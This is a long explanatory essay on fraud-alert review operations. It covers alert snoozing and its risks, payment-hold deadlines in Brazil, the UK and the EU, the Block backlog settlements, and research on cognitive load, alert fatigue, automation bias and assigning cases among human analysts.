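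Of the four, only *reschedule* comes with a return time in SAS's description. For the others, the customer may have to bring the case back. SAS supplies ready-made notes for customers who could not be reached. They record voicemails left on the customer's mobile, home and work phones, and include an instruction to confirm the transactions when the customer calls back. Only one of the two versions records that a block is in place. A customer with a blocked payment has a good reason to call, but one whose payment went through may well ignore a voicemail from someone claiming to be the bank, since fraudsters leave the same kind of message. Cases without a block therefore most need a scheduled return, because their customers are the least likely to call back.

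SAS queues can also show alerts only during calling hours, which makes sense when the next step is a phone call. An alert raised at 11 p.m. then waits until morning. If the payment is on hold, the wait delays it, but otherwise the fraud may be complete before a reviewer sees the alert.

### Snoozing one type of alert for one customer

Some customers repeatedly set off the same alert for innocent reasons. A small importer who pays a supplier €20,000 every few weeks may trip a rule for large payments each time, and after the third investigation the reviewer knows what the answer will be.

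Salv, a company that sells software for detecting financial crime, lets reviewers snooze a monitoring rule, which switches it off for one customer. According to Salv's guide *Monitoring alert*, the reviewer must choose the rule (Salv calls it a scenario), set an end date and write a comment. The snooze ends at the start of the chosen day, so one set to end on 6 April last applies on 5 April. The reviewer can also set a limit on the total value of the customer's transactions. The customer's other rules keep running, and the software logs when each snooze started and ended.

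Salv gives an example with a limit of €50,000. The customer has made transactions worth €45,000 since the snooze began and now makes one of €10,000. This brings the total to €55,000, which is over the limit, so the software ends the snooze and then checks the €10,000 payment against the rule. If it let the payment through before ending the snooze, a thief could take any amount in one transfer.

The rule may still check the payment, find nothing wrong and raise no alert. The limit also leaves some room for fraud. With €45,000 already counted toward the limit, a thief who took over the account could send €4,900 without triggering the snoozed rule. On the first day of the snooze, the thief could send almost €50,000 in one or more payments.

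The total includes both incoming and outgoing payments, whatever their status. A customer who receives €30,000 from a buyer and pays €20,000 to a supplier has used up the whole allowance. The snooze therefore ends sooner than it would with a limit on outgoing payments alone. This is the safer error, but it may surprise a reviewer who thinks of the limit as the amount the customer can spend.

Whether a snooze is worth the risk depends on how many false alarms it prevents and how much fraud it could hide. Suppose a bank snoozes one rule for 90 days for 500 customers who would each have set off two false alarms a month. The snoozes save reviewers about 3,000 alerts. If thieves take over one account in 1,000 each year, the bank should expect about 0.12 takeovers among these customers during the 90 days. With a €50,000 limit, the expected loss is at most about €6,000, or €2 for each alert avoided,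 which is probably less than a review costs. If takeovers were ten times as common, the cost would be up to €20 per alert, and the decision would be much closer. Without the limit, the bank couldn't put an upper bound on the loss.

The calculation also shows why the reason for the snooze matters. A reviewer who investigated the importer's payments learned that the importer is honest and pays that supplier, but the snooze covers large payments to anyone. The comment "known customer, regular large payments" would still be true on the day someone stole the account, because the theft doesn't change the customer's history. A snooze limited to one customer and one recipient would fit the evidence better, although reviewers would have to set up more snoozes.

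### Why repeated alarms add little

*Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (Handler, Feied and Gillam, 2022) formally analyzes snoozing in hospitals. It considers a system that repeatedly predicts whether a patient is about to have an emergency and sounds an alarm each time it predicts one. Once the first correct alarm has brought the doctors, another one ten minutes later about the same emergency gives them no new information and interrupts their work.

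In their main example, the system makes a prediction every ten minutes for two hours. It sounds eight alarms, at minutes 20, 30, 40, 50, 80, 100, 110 and 120. The first four are false, the next two correctly warn of one emergency, and the last two correctly warn of a second. The doctors need only one alarm for each emergency, so two alarms are useful and six are unwanted.

Now let every alarm start a 40-minute snooze:

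- The false alarm at 20 sounds and silences the ones at 30, 40 and 50.
- The alarm at 80 sounds and gives warning of the first emergency. It silences the ones at 100 and 110.
- The snooze has ended by 120, so that alarm sounds and gives warning of the second emergency.

The staff hear three alarms instead of eight, only one of them unwanted, and still get a warning of both emergencies.

The usual measures of accuracy don't capture this improvement. Recall, the share of positive cases that the system catches, would fall from 67% to 33% if the silenced alarms counted as negative predictions, because each repeat would become a miss. Handler and colleagues therefore score alarms by how useful they are. The first correct alarm for an emergency earns 1 point of benefit, a false alarm does 1 point of harm, and a correct but redundant alarm does 0.2 points of harm. They then calculate

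useful share = benefit / (benefit + harm)

Without snoozing, this is 2 / (2 + 4 + 2 × 0.2), or 31%. With snoozing it is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%.

The main danger is that a snooze hides a new event if the event begins before the snooze ends and sets off the same kind of alarm as the old one. In the example, the system first detected the second emergency at minute 110, but the snooze that began at minute 80 was still running, so the staff heard nothing until minute 120. A 50-minute snooze would have silenced that alarm too, and the staff would have had no warning of the second emergency within the two hours.

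The scoring method gives 1 point of benefit whether the first audible alarm comes at 110 or 120, so the late warning gets full credit. That may be reasonable for some medical uses, but not for payments. In a Brazilian fraud case described by Zeimarani and colleagues, the accounts that first received the stolen money passed it on within two to four minutes. A fraud team using this method should reduce the benefit as the chance of stopping the money falls.

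Repeated alerts can also mean more in fraud than in the hospital example. Five payments on one card in ten minutes may produce five alerts about one theft, and if the reviewer blocks the card after the first, the other four add nothing. But if the reviewer judged the first payment genuine, the next four are evidence against that judgement, because the speed of the payments is itself suspicious. Grouping the alerts into one case and showing the reviewer the count would keep this evidence without the repeated interruptions. Handler and colleagues suggest letting a snooze end early if the system makes a new prediction with greater certainty, which for a fraud rule could mean a new alert with a much higher score.

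They also tested snoozing on a public set of blood-pressure readings, with a model that predicted high blood pressure in the next 24 hours. With the best settings they found for each approach, a 24-hour snooze cut unwanted alarms from 23 to 11, and the system caught half of the events with or without it. The percentages they report imply that it caught only about five events, so the result is more an illustration than a reliable estimate.

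No patient or doctor responded to the alarms in that test, and none of this evidence involves fraud reviewers. Handler and colleagues searched the literature and found no earlier work in any field on temporarily silencing a prediction system's alarms. Salv's guide explains how to use its feature but reports no results. A bank could fairly easily run a controlled test by choosing customers with repeated false alarms, snoozing the rule for a random half of them, and comparing fraud losses and reviewer time between the two groups. It would need many customers, because the earlier illustration produced only about one takeover for every 4,000 customers snoozed.

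### When time runs out on a hold

A hold can protect the money only while it lasts. In Brazil, a bank may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. The simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, published in September 2026, assumes that a transfer still waiting for review when the hold ends goes through, so an overworked team would let payments through without reviewing them.

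The simulation has 1.08 million accounts, which make about 36 million transfers in 30 days. Software scores each transfer and lets it pass, blocks it or holds it for a team of six analysts, who take alerts in the order they arrive. In one version, the analysts' hours are spread evenly over the day, and 52% of alerts expire before anyone decides on them. In another, the team works the same number of hours but has more people on duty when more alerts arrive, and only 2% expire. This change in schedule reduces the share of victims' money lost from about 27% to 12%.

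The results for a rule with fixed thresholds show that this large gain from a new rota disappears quickly as the team gets smaller. The loss for six analysts differs slightly from the 12% above because the table averages ten runs of the simulation and the 12% figure averages twenty.

| Analysts | Alerts that expired | Victims' money lost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 13% |
| 5 | 19% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 29% |
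| 3 | 77% | 34% |

There are enough alerts to keep five analysts busy all the time, so four should be able to handle about 80% of them. Yet well over half expire, probably because the analysts take the oldest alerts first. When the queue is overloaded, most of an alert's half hour has passed before an analyst opens it, and the transfer may go through while the analyst is still reading. Taking the newest alerts first, or skipping any that are too old to finish, might waste less of the analysts' time, but the published comparison doesn't include either approach.

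It does include a rule that raises the threshold for an alert as the queue grows. With three analysts, only 12% of alerts expired under this rule, compared with 77% under the fixed rule, but victims lost about the same share of their money (31% and 32%). The queue-aware rule stopped 40% of the victims' money before it left their accounts, and the fixed rule stopped 24%. The fixed rule made up the difference by interrupting more of the later transfers between criminals' accounts, which it could do because the simulation applies one rule at every bank in the country. A bank acting alone can't count on that, so the queue-aware rule looks like the better choice for it when staff are short.

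Fraud losses more than doubled with three analysts instead of six, but a manager could easily miss this because complaints from genuine customers would have dropped by two thirds. The fixed rule and the team together wrongly refused 404 legitimate transfers in 20 days with six analysts and only 127 with three, because fewer alerts reached a person. The simulator records whether a rule, an analyst or the expiry of the hold decided each transfer. Real systems should do the same, since an expired alert otherwise looks like an approval.

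Zeimarani and colleagues had no public data on review times or analysts' accuracy, so they assumed both. In their simulation, half of the reviews take longer than six minutes. The analysts refuse 85% of the transfers they review that follow an account takeover, but only 55% of those in which a fraudster has deceived the customer. They also refuse 3% of legitimate transfers. If real reviews took three minutes, a team of three might cope well. The figures for expired alerts therefore show how a queue with a deadline behaves under these assumptions, and are not a sound basis for deciding how many people a bank should hire.

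### British and European rules on delaying payments

British banks can delay a suspicious transfer for days, rather than the minutes allowed in Brazil. Ordinarily, a bank must get a transfer to the recipient's bank by the end of the business day after it receives the order, according to the law firm Freshfields. Since 30 October 2024, it has been able to delay a suspicious transfer until the end of the fourth business day. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, sets out the conditions in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024).

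By the end of the next business day, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. If a customer orders a transfer on a Thursday, the bank has until the end of Friday to do this. If it does, it can hold the money until the end of the following Wednesday. If a reviewer first opens the alert on Monday, the bank can no longer use the extra time.

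The FCA says an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious and is at first only a reason to ask more questions. A flag that shows only an unusual pattern is therefore unlikely to justify delaying the payment. To delay it, the bank needs an "objective factual foundation", which can include the results of its fraud software.

The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and it must send the payment as soon as it establishes that it should. It can't delay every suspicious payment by four days as a matter of policy. It must tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day, unless the law forbids this or the bank also suspects the payer. The money stays in the payer's account, where it earns interest but can't be spent.

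The bank must also cover any interest and charges the customer incurs because of the delay, even if it later sends the payment. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment. The FCA expects banks to record the grounds for each delay, how long it lasted and whether the payment went ahead. An auditor could use these records to calculate how often a hold ended in a refusal.

The rules apply to sterling transfers within the UK but not to card payments that the recipient starts, so the shop selling the headphones can't rely on them. Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious on the fourth day but had no new evidence. The FCA replied that a delay does not change the conditions for refusing a payment. The bank has to decide by the end of that day.

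EU law sets the same ordinary deadline, the end of the next business day, but the Payment Services Directive now in force has no equivalent of the British extension. Instant transfers in euros must reach the recipient within ten seconds. No reviewer can investigate a payment in that time, so the bank's software has to either send it or reject it.

A new Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption. The final compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is dated 17 April. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee backed the regulation on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

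The regulation strengthens the rules on monitoring transactions, including real-time monitoring of instant transfers, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before the autumn of 2028. Banks will then have 15 business days to refund customers tricked by fraudsters who pose as the bank, subject to conditions. The UK introduced its own refund requirement for deceived customers in October 2024, three weeks before the rules on delaying payments. Having to repay victims gives banks a stronger reason to hold doubtful payments, and probably also to hold more payments that turn out to be genuine.

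### When waiting is worth it

The best reason to defer a decision is that better evidence is on its way. The merchant's costs show how much that evidence can be worth. Let m be the expected cost of the better immediate choice, approving or refusing, and let q be the chance that the customer answers a message in time and settles the question. If the money or the goods stay put in the meantime, waiting saves on average

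q × m − d

where d is the cost of the delay, including the message and the risk of annoying a genuine buyer.

For a $100 order with a 21% chance of fraud, m is about $63. If half of customers answer within a day, waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than about $32. For the same order with a 2% chance of fraud, approval has an expected cost of $6, so waiting is worthwhile only if it costs less than $3. A reviewer with no "later" option has to guess in both cases, even though in the first a day's delay could replace an expensive guess with the customer's answer.

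The formula also shows when deferral is pointless. If nobody contacts the customer and no other evidence is due, q is zero, and the reviewer will face the same screen tomorrow, having lost a day. If the goods ship anyway, the answer will come too late to prevent the loss. A deferral button could require the reviewer to name the awaited evidence, such as "customer's reply" or "earlier bank's answer". A reviewer who couldn't name any would have a good reason to decide now.

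A quick confirmation settles little when a fraudster has deceived the customer, but a delay can still help. Banks told the FCA that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by sending the money through another bank. They wanted to use the delay to talk the customer out of the payment, and the guidance allows this. A reviewer who releases the money as soon as the customer says "yes, it's me" loses that opportunity.

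### Hard choices and hidden backlogs

People also put off a decision because it is difficult. In *Choice Under Conflict* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine a one-day sale of CD players. When the shop offered one popular model at a low price, 34% said they would wait until they knew more. When it also offered a better, more expensive model that was just as much of a bargain, 46% said they would wait. When the second model was instead clearly worse than the first, only 24% said they would wait.

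The low price was the same in every version, and people could not expect to learn more by waiting in one version than in another. More people chose to wait when they had good reasons for two different choices. A fraud reviewer faces the same conflict when an order has a strange address but comes from a customer with a long, clean history. The percentages come from a questionnaire about buying a CD player, so they don't carry over to fraud review. But the pattern suggests that reviewers will tend to defer cases with evenly balanced evidence, whether or not more evidence is coming.

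Postponing hard cases can make a reviewer's results look better than they are. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 cases, 20 of them hard. Both get 4 of the 80 easy cases wrong. The first reviewer also decides the hard cases and gets 8 wrong, for an accuracy of 88%. The second postpones all 20 and has an accuracy of 95% on the cases decided. A manager should therefore look at how many cases each reviewer postponed and how those cases turned out.

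Tversky and Shafir also tested deadlines by offering students $5 to fill in and return a long questionnaire. Of the students who had five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those who had three weeks and 25% of those who had no deadline. This is a good argument for giving every deferred case a return date, as Salv requires, and for making that date early.

A fraud team can also defer thousands of cases without anyone choosing to. If 1,050 alerts arrive each day and the reviewers close 1,000, the team handles 95% of its work but has more than 18,000 unopened alerts after a year.

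The payment company Block had a backlog of about that size in 2018, though of money-laundering alerts rather than fraud flags, and it grew to over 169,000 by 2020. These figures come from the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025) on Cash App, Block's service for sending money by phone. Block agreed to pay $40 million to settle the case, which also covered other failings, according to Axios' *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures* (2025).

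NYDFS found two main causes of the backlog. Block failed to predict how many alerts its growing customer base would generate and how many staff it would need to review them, and it introduced new monitoring tools that raised still more alerts. Better detection can therefore make oversight worse if the number of reviewers stays the same, because each extra alert lengthens the wait for the others.

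Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to review it and recommend whether to report the customer to the authorities. Between February 2021 and September 2022, investigations began an average of 70 days after the alert, ten days past the deadline for that recommendation. Reports were filed after 129 days on average, and some took more than a year. In the first table's terms, Block postponed its decisions while the money could still move. NYDFS concluded that the delays allowed potentially illegal activity to continue on Block's platforms for an extended period.

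Delay also harmed fraud victims, according to US states that reached a separate $45 million settlement with Block in July 2026. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings announces $45 million multistate settlement with Block Inc* (2026) says delays made it impossible for victims to get stolen money back from scammers, and that Block failed to investigate unauthorised transactions.

The number of alerts closed each day would have given little warning of Block's problem, because a team can close more alerts every month and still fall further behind. The age of the oldest open alert is harder to misread. If it rises by a day every day, nobody is closing the oldest alerts.

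## Cognitive load: volume, time pressure, rarity and fatigue

When more alerts arrive than a team can review, either the backlog grows, as Block's did, or each review gets shorter. A manager may not notice shorter reviews because they keep the backlog down. How shorter reviews affect decisions depends partly on cognitive load, the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory.

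Some of the load, which psychologists call intrinsic load, comes from the case itself. An order with a strange address, a new device and a ten-year-old account is hard to judge on any screen because the reviewer has to weigh the facts against each other. The way the screen presents the work adds extraneous load. If the customer's earlier orders are in another program, the reviewer has to remember the delivery address while switching windows, and may have to read past thirty irrelevant fields to find it again. A better layout can remove extraneous load while leaving the whole decision to the reviewer.

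Workload is the amount of work a person has to do in a given time. A reviewer with 200 obvious false alarms to close has a heavy workload but little cognitive load at any one moment, and may be bored. Cognitive load is high for a reviewer who spends all afternoon on a single case, tracing a chain of mule accounts. Tiredness differs from both because it is a state of the person, and it can make an easy case feel hard at the end of a night shift. More staff would reduce workload and a break would reduce tiredness, but a badly designed review screen would still need to be fixed separately.

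### A queue with no slack

In their simulation of Brazilian payments, Zeimarani and colleagues assumed a median review time of six minutes. A few reviews take much longer, so the mean is higher:

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2) = 6 × exp(0.6² / 2) ≈ 7.2 minutes

Here σ sets how much review times vary. At this pace one reviewer clears about eight alerts an hour, and a team of six about 50. If 40 alerts arrive each hour, the team is busy 80% of the time. A 25% increase, to 50 an hour, leaves no spare capacity. At 55 an hour the team falls behind by five alerts every hour, or 40 in an eight-hour shift, unless it cuts the average review to about 6.5 minutes.

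Delays build up before the slack runs out, because alerts sometimes arrive in bunches. Suppose that alerts arrive at random around a steady average and that reviewers take the oldest first. For a reviewer with a separate queue, the standard formula is

average wait = u / (1 − u) × m × (1 + c) / 2

where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy, m is the mean review time, and c measures how much review times vary (about 0.43 here). The table also gives approximate waits for six reviewers who share a queue.

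| Share of time busy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, six sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 95% | 98 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Alerts wait about seven times as long on average when a team is busy 95% of the time as when it is busy 80% of the time. A shared queue shortens waits a great deal because each alert goes to whoever is free first.

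A long queue does not change how long the simulated analysts take over a case or how often they recognise fraud. Real reviewers who can see the queue growing are likely to work faster and may check less.

### Less time to disagree

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues asked people to predict students' results with the help of an AI model, and varied the time allowed for each prediction between 10 and 25 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people with more time were more likely to give a different answer.

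Ten seconds is very short for a fraud review, but 25 is close to real practice. The merchant's analysts took roughly 40 seconds per order, excluding time added for escalations, and they had no deadline in the experiment. A 25-second limit would probably make them skip something, such as checking the customer's earlier orders. If the screen recommends refusal, skipping that check means they agree with the recommendation more often. If the screen shows no score, a hurried reviewer might approve any order that doesn't immediately look strange.

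The student task does not show how large the effect would be for professionals, who know which facts to read first. But it suggests that experiments without deadlines may overestimate how often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes on a busy day.

### When fraud is rare

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. The best evidence from professionals comes from breast-cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers.

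Part of this change is sensible, because the same evidence justifies less suspicion when fraud is rare. Suppose a fraud reviewer notices a pattern that is ten times as common among frauds as among legitimate cases. The pattern raises the chance of fraud to 91% if half of all cases are fraudulent, and to 64% if 15% are. If only one flag in 600 is correct, as in the earlier example of credit transfers, the chance is still under 2%. Given the merchant's costs, the reviewer should refuse the first two cases and approve the third. A reviewer who misses more fraud when it is rare may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly, but there is a risk that the reviewer also stops looking for evidence.

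If one flag in 600 is correct, a reviewer who clears eight flags an hour would see a fraud about once every 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks. At the merchant, where 15% of orders in the review band are fraudulent, a reviewer would see several an hour. The mammography result is much more relevant to the first reviewer's work than to the second's.

In the merchant's two experiments, the analysts caught a larger share of the frauds when fraud was rarer, which does not fit the same pattern. But the experiments used different orders and allowed different answers, so they are a poor test of rarity's effect.

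A radiologist also has to search a mammogram for a tumour, whereas most fraud screens show evidence such as an address mismatch in the same place every time. Rarity probably does more harm when an investigator has to search months of transactions for one suspicious payment.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to give alerts less attention after many have proved false or unimportant. Unlike tiredness, it isn't fixed by a night's sleep, because the alerts remain as unreliable as before. It also differs from the effect of rarity, because an alert about a common problem can still be useless, for instance if the reader already knows about the problem.

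Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined several possible causes of alert fatigue separately in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. They studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, whose software warned them about drugs and reminded them about recommended care. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

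Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference. Clinicians also did not gradually stop responding to newly introduced reminders, as they might have if exposure alone had dulled their attention.

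These records come from ordinary practice, which is a strength, but nobody assigned the extra reminders at random. Patients who prompt many reminders are often sicker, and a doctor may have good reasons to postpone some of the recommended care. Acceptance is also a poor measure of correctness, because a clinician is right to reject a useless reminder.

In fraud review, the closest match is a rule that repeatedly raises the same alert about the same customer, like the importer who pays a supplier every few weeks. If the clinical findings carry over, removing those repeats would improve analysts' attention more than reducing the total number of cases. One important difference is that a clinician can dismiss a reminder and carry on treating the patient, whereas a fraud analyst's whole job is to decide alerts. An analyst can't ignore an alert, but can close it after a glance.

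People who watch computer networks for attacks do work that looks more like fraud review. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, link alert fatigue in these teams to the number of alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure. Their own tests used fixed rules instead of analysts, so the results are not evidence of fatigue, but the weighting they assume helps explain why false alarms are so common. They treat a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, any alert with a chance of attack above 1 / (1 + 10), about 9%, is worth investigating. Near that threshold, a team will investigate ten harmless alerts for every attack. The calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms on attention, so a threshold that is correct on paper may produce the false alarms that wear people out.

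### Decline over a shift

Decision fatigue is a supposed decline in the quality of people's decisions after they have made many of them. Researchers often test for it by checking whether people increasingly choose the default, meaning the option that takes the least effort. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021), one of the few studies of financial staff, examined 26,501 credit applications decided by officers at a large bank. The officers approved fewer applications around midday than early or late in the day. Baer and Schnall treated refusal as the default and estimated that the bank would have gained an extra $509,023 in one month if officers had approved applications at the early-morning rate.

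This is closer to fraud review than any laboratory task, since the officers were professionals deciding whether to let a customer have money. But approvals recovered later in the day, whereas a simple build-up of fatigue would have made the last hours the worst. The recovery could be explained by a lunch break or by differences between the applications officers decided at different times.

Critics have raised that second possibility about the best-known study in this field. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso found that Israeli parole judges ruled in prisoners' favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011) that the order of the cases was not random,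 because prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break.

Laboratory support has also weakened for a related theory, that self-control draws on a limited resource that effort uses up. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) tested the theory in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Their tasks took minutes, so the result provides little evidence about the eighth hour of a shift.

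There is somewhat better evidence that long stretches of reviewing reduce accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 mammography study in which radiologists' rate of correctly recalling patients for further tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. At 40 seconds an order, a fraud reviewer would handle 100 orders in just over an hour. It isn't safe to assume the same drop in fraud review, but the number of cases since the last break may be more useful to record than the time of day.

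Fraud queues can have the same problem as the parole hearings. If software sends reviewers the highest-scoring cases first, the cases at the end of a shift will include less fraud, and reviewers should refuse fewer of them. A company could test for fatigue by planting cases with known answers at random points in the day and comparing error rates between earlier and later ones.

### Wrong computer advice under load

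*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people with more to think about rely more on a computer that is wrong. In the experiment, 120 medical students in their last two years received a list of medicines to prescribe for each of nine imaginary patients. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out.

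The software gave correct warnings for three patients and no warnings for another three. For the remaining three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one instead. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the system's built-in drug reference.

The researchers varied load through the complexity of the case and through interruptions. A simple case had three medicines and six pieces of information in all, while a complex one had eight medicines and 17 pieces. In some simple cases, the software interrupted the student with a dose calculation that required remembering three facts.

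| Case | Missed the dangerous medicine, no advice | Missed it, correct advice | Missed it, wrong advice | Left out the safe medicine after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 46% | 8% | 79% | 69% |
| Simple, interrupted | 55% | 8% | 79% | 60% |
| Complex | 48% | 9% | 75% | 64% |

The quality of the advice made a large difference. When the software did not flag a dangerous medicine, students missed it far more often than when they had no software. Complexity and interruptions made no significant difference to either kind of error.

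This is good evidence that people can follow bad advice without being under a heavy load, but weaker evidence that load is harmless. Students without advice did about as badly on simple cases as on complex ones, so the extra material may not have made the dangerous medicine much harder to recognise. The simple cases may also have been demanding enough to produce most of the effect, and the students were not under time pressure.

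### Checking mattered, but it was no guarantee

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera used the software's logs from the same experiment to check whether each student had opened the drug reference and for how long, excluding the interrupted cases. Students who did not open the page about the medicine behind a false alert were more likely to obey the alert. But 46% of those who did open it still left out the safe medicine, although the page contradicted the alert.

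Students who opened the reference spent about 34% of their time reading it with no computer advice, 27% with wrong advice and 18% with correct advice. Some of that reduction is intended, since a correct warning saves a search. But students can't tell in advance which warnings are correct.

Students also checked less when they had more material to review. The share of time they spent on the reference fell from 34% in simple cases to 20% in complex ones. Median total time rose from 2 minutes 45 seconds to 5 minutes 25 seconds, but the complex cases had eight medicines instead of three, so the time per medicine fell from 55 seconds to about 41, even though students had no time limit.

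Whether students checked the reference predicted their errors better than the complexity of the case did. The experiment did not test the effect of making checking harder, because the reference was always equally easy to open. To test that, researchers would have to put it behind a second login for half the students. A fraud team could run a similar test by showing the customer's earlier orders on the main screen for some reviewers and in another program for the rest.

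An earlier analysis of these students found that those who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced a lower cognitive load than those who caught it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera take this to mean that the students who missed it had put less thought into the task. Catching the medicine could also have raised the load, since noticing a problem creates extra work. Either way, a manager can't assume that reviewers who find the job easy are doing it well. Similarly, the analysts liked AI summaries that reduced their mental effort, but that doesn't show that the summaries helped them review well.

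Either one in three or one in eight medicines was dangerous, and the lower rate is close to the merchant's 15%, so the results transfer fairly well to fraud in that respect. However, the students were beginners, while an experienced fraud analyst knows many warning signs without looking them up.

### Sharing cases among simulated analysts

Some researchers try to limit overload by choosing who reviews each alert. Suppose Ana is right about 95% of scams and 90% of stolen cards, and Ben is right about 60% and 85%. There is one case of each kind, and each reviewer has time for only one. If the stolen card arrives first and software gives it to Ana, who is better at both kinds, Ben gets the scam. The expected number of correct decisions is then 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.5. If Ana gets the scam and Ben gets the stolen card, it is 0.95 + 0.85 = 1.8. Software can find this better assignment by looking at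 the whole batch before assigning any cases.

Testing this idea requires thousands of decisions by identifiable reviewers on cases with known outcomes, and companies do not publish such records. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, therefore created 50 artificial fraud analysts to review a million synthetic applications for bank accounts. The errors of each analyst follow two formulas:

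chance of refusing a legitimate applicant = S(a − k × s)

chance of accepting a fraudulent applicant = S(b + k × s)

S converts any number into a probability. The values a and b set the analyst's basic error rates, and k sets how much the details of the application matter. The value s combines those details with the fraud score, using different weights for each analyst, and a higher s makes the analyst more likely to accept. Some analysts rely heavily on the fraud score, some use only a few facts, and some are biased against applicants aged 50 or over.

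Each analyst can take only a fixed number of cases from a batch. The researchers compared two ways of assigning cases within those limits. One was random, and the other used software that had learned to predict each analyst's errors to optimise assignments across the whole batch. The table shows the loss, which is the number of missed frauds plus about 0.054 for each wrong refusal. The ranges cover different batch sizes and workloads. Software alone, without analysts, had a loss of 918.

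| Simulated team | Loss, random assignment | Loss, optimised assignment |
|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard analysts | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Analysts who lean on the score | 813–816 | 783–810 |
| Analysts who use few facts | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Analysts biased against older applicants | 712–736 | 682–714 |

Random assignment did better than optimised assignment for the mixed and standard teams, but worse for the other three. Alves and colleagues suggest that the simpler analysts were easier to predict, and that the records contained too few frauds to learn the others' habits. Real analysts are probably at least as hard to predict as the standard ones. The loss also does not account for who is harmed by the errors, and it was lowest for the team biased against older applicants.

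A later system from the same group, DeCCaF, did better. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) trained one model on the decisions of a team of nine simulated analysts and used a solver to find the best assignment of cases within each analyst's capacity. They report that the system cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% across six scenarios. Their figures imply savings of 1% to 19% compared with random assignment. In the scenario with the smallest saving, the system beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs, about what chance would produce.

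Alves and colleagues also point out that if the software sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise and may exceed a weaker colleague's. They propose giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply new data for the model.

Both systems limit how many cases a person receives, but an analyst's last case of the day is exactly as accurate as the first would have been. FALCON, which Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues published in April 2026, adds fatigue. It decides whether a person or an AI model should classify each image in a series, and takes into account how many the person has already done. The simulated person's accuracy, w, depends on that number, n:

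up to the peak: w = start + (peak − start) × (n / n₁)²

after the peak: w = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k × (n − n₂)))

Accuracy peaks after n₁ images and has fallen halfway to its floor by n₂, with k setting how steep the fall is. With one of the example settings in a session of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 images, and drops to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. At the merchant's pace, a reviewer would be nearly perfect at first and wrong more than a quarter of the time about an hour later.

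FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods on all four sets of images, averaged over every possible division of work between the person and the AI. When each method had trained on the fatigue pattern it was tested on, FALCON's lead over the next-best method was 0.8 percentage points with little fatigue, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. The lead grows because the other methods treat people's accuracy as constant, which is less true the faster the simulated person tires.

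Zhang and colleagues programmed the decline themselves, so the results show how much it helps to allow for fatigue if fatigue works as they assumed. They used images of everyday objects, tissue, bone and scenes that evoke emotions, not fraud cases. Every image tires the simulated person equally, whereas a fraud reviewer may close one alert in ten seconds and spend half an hour on the next. The simulated person also doesn't recover until the next session, so the results can't show how much a short break would help.

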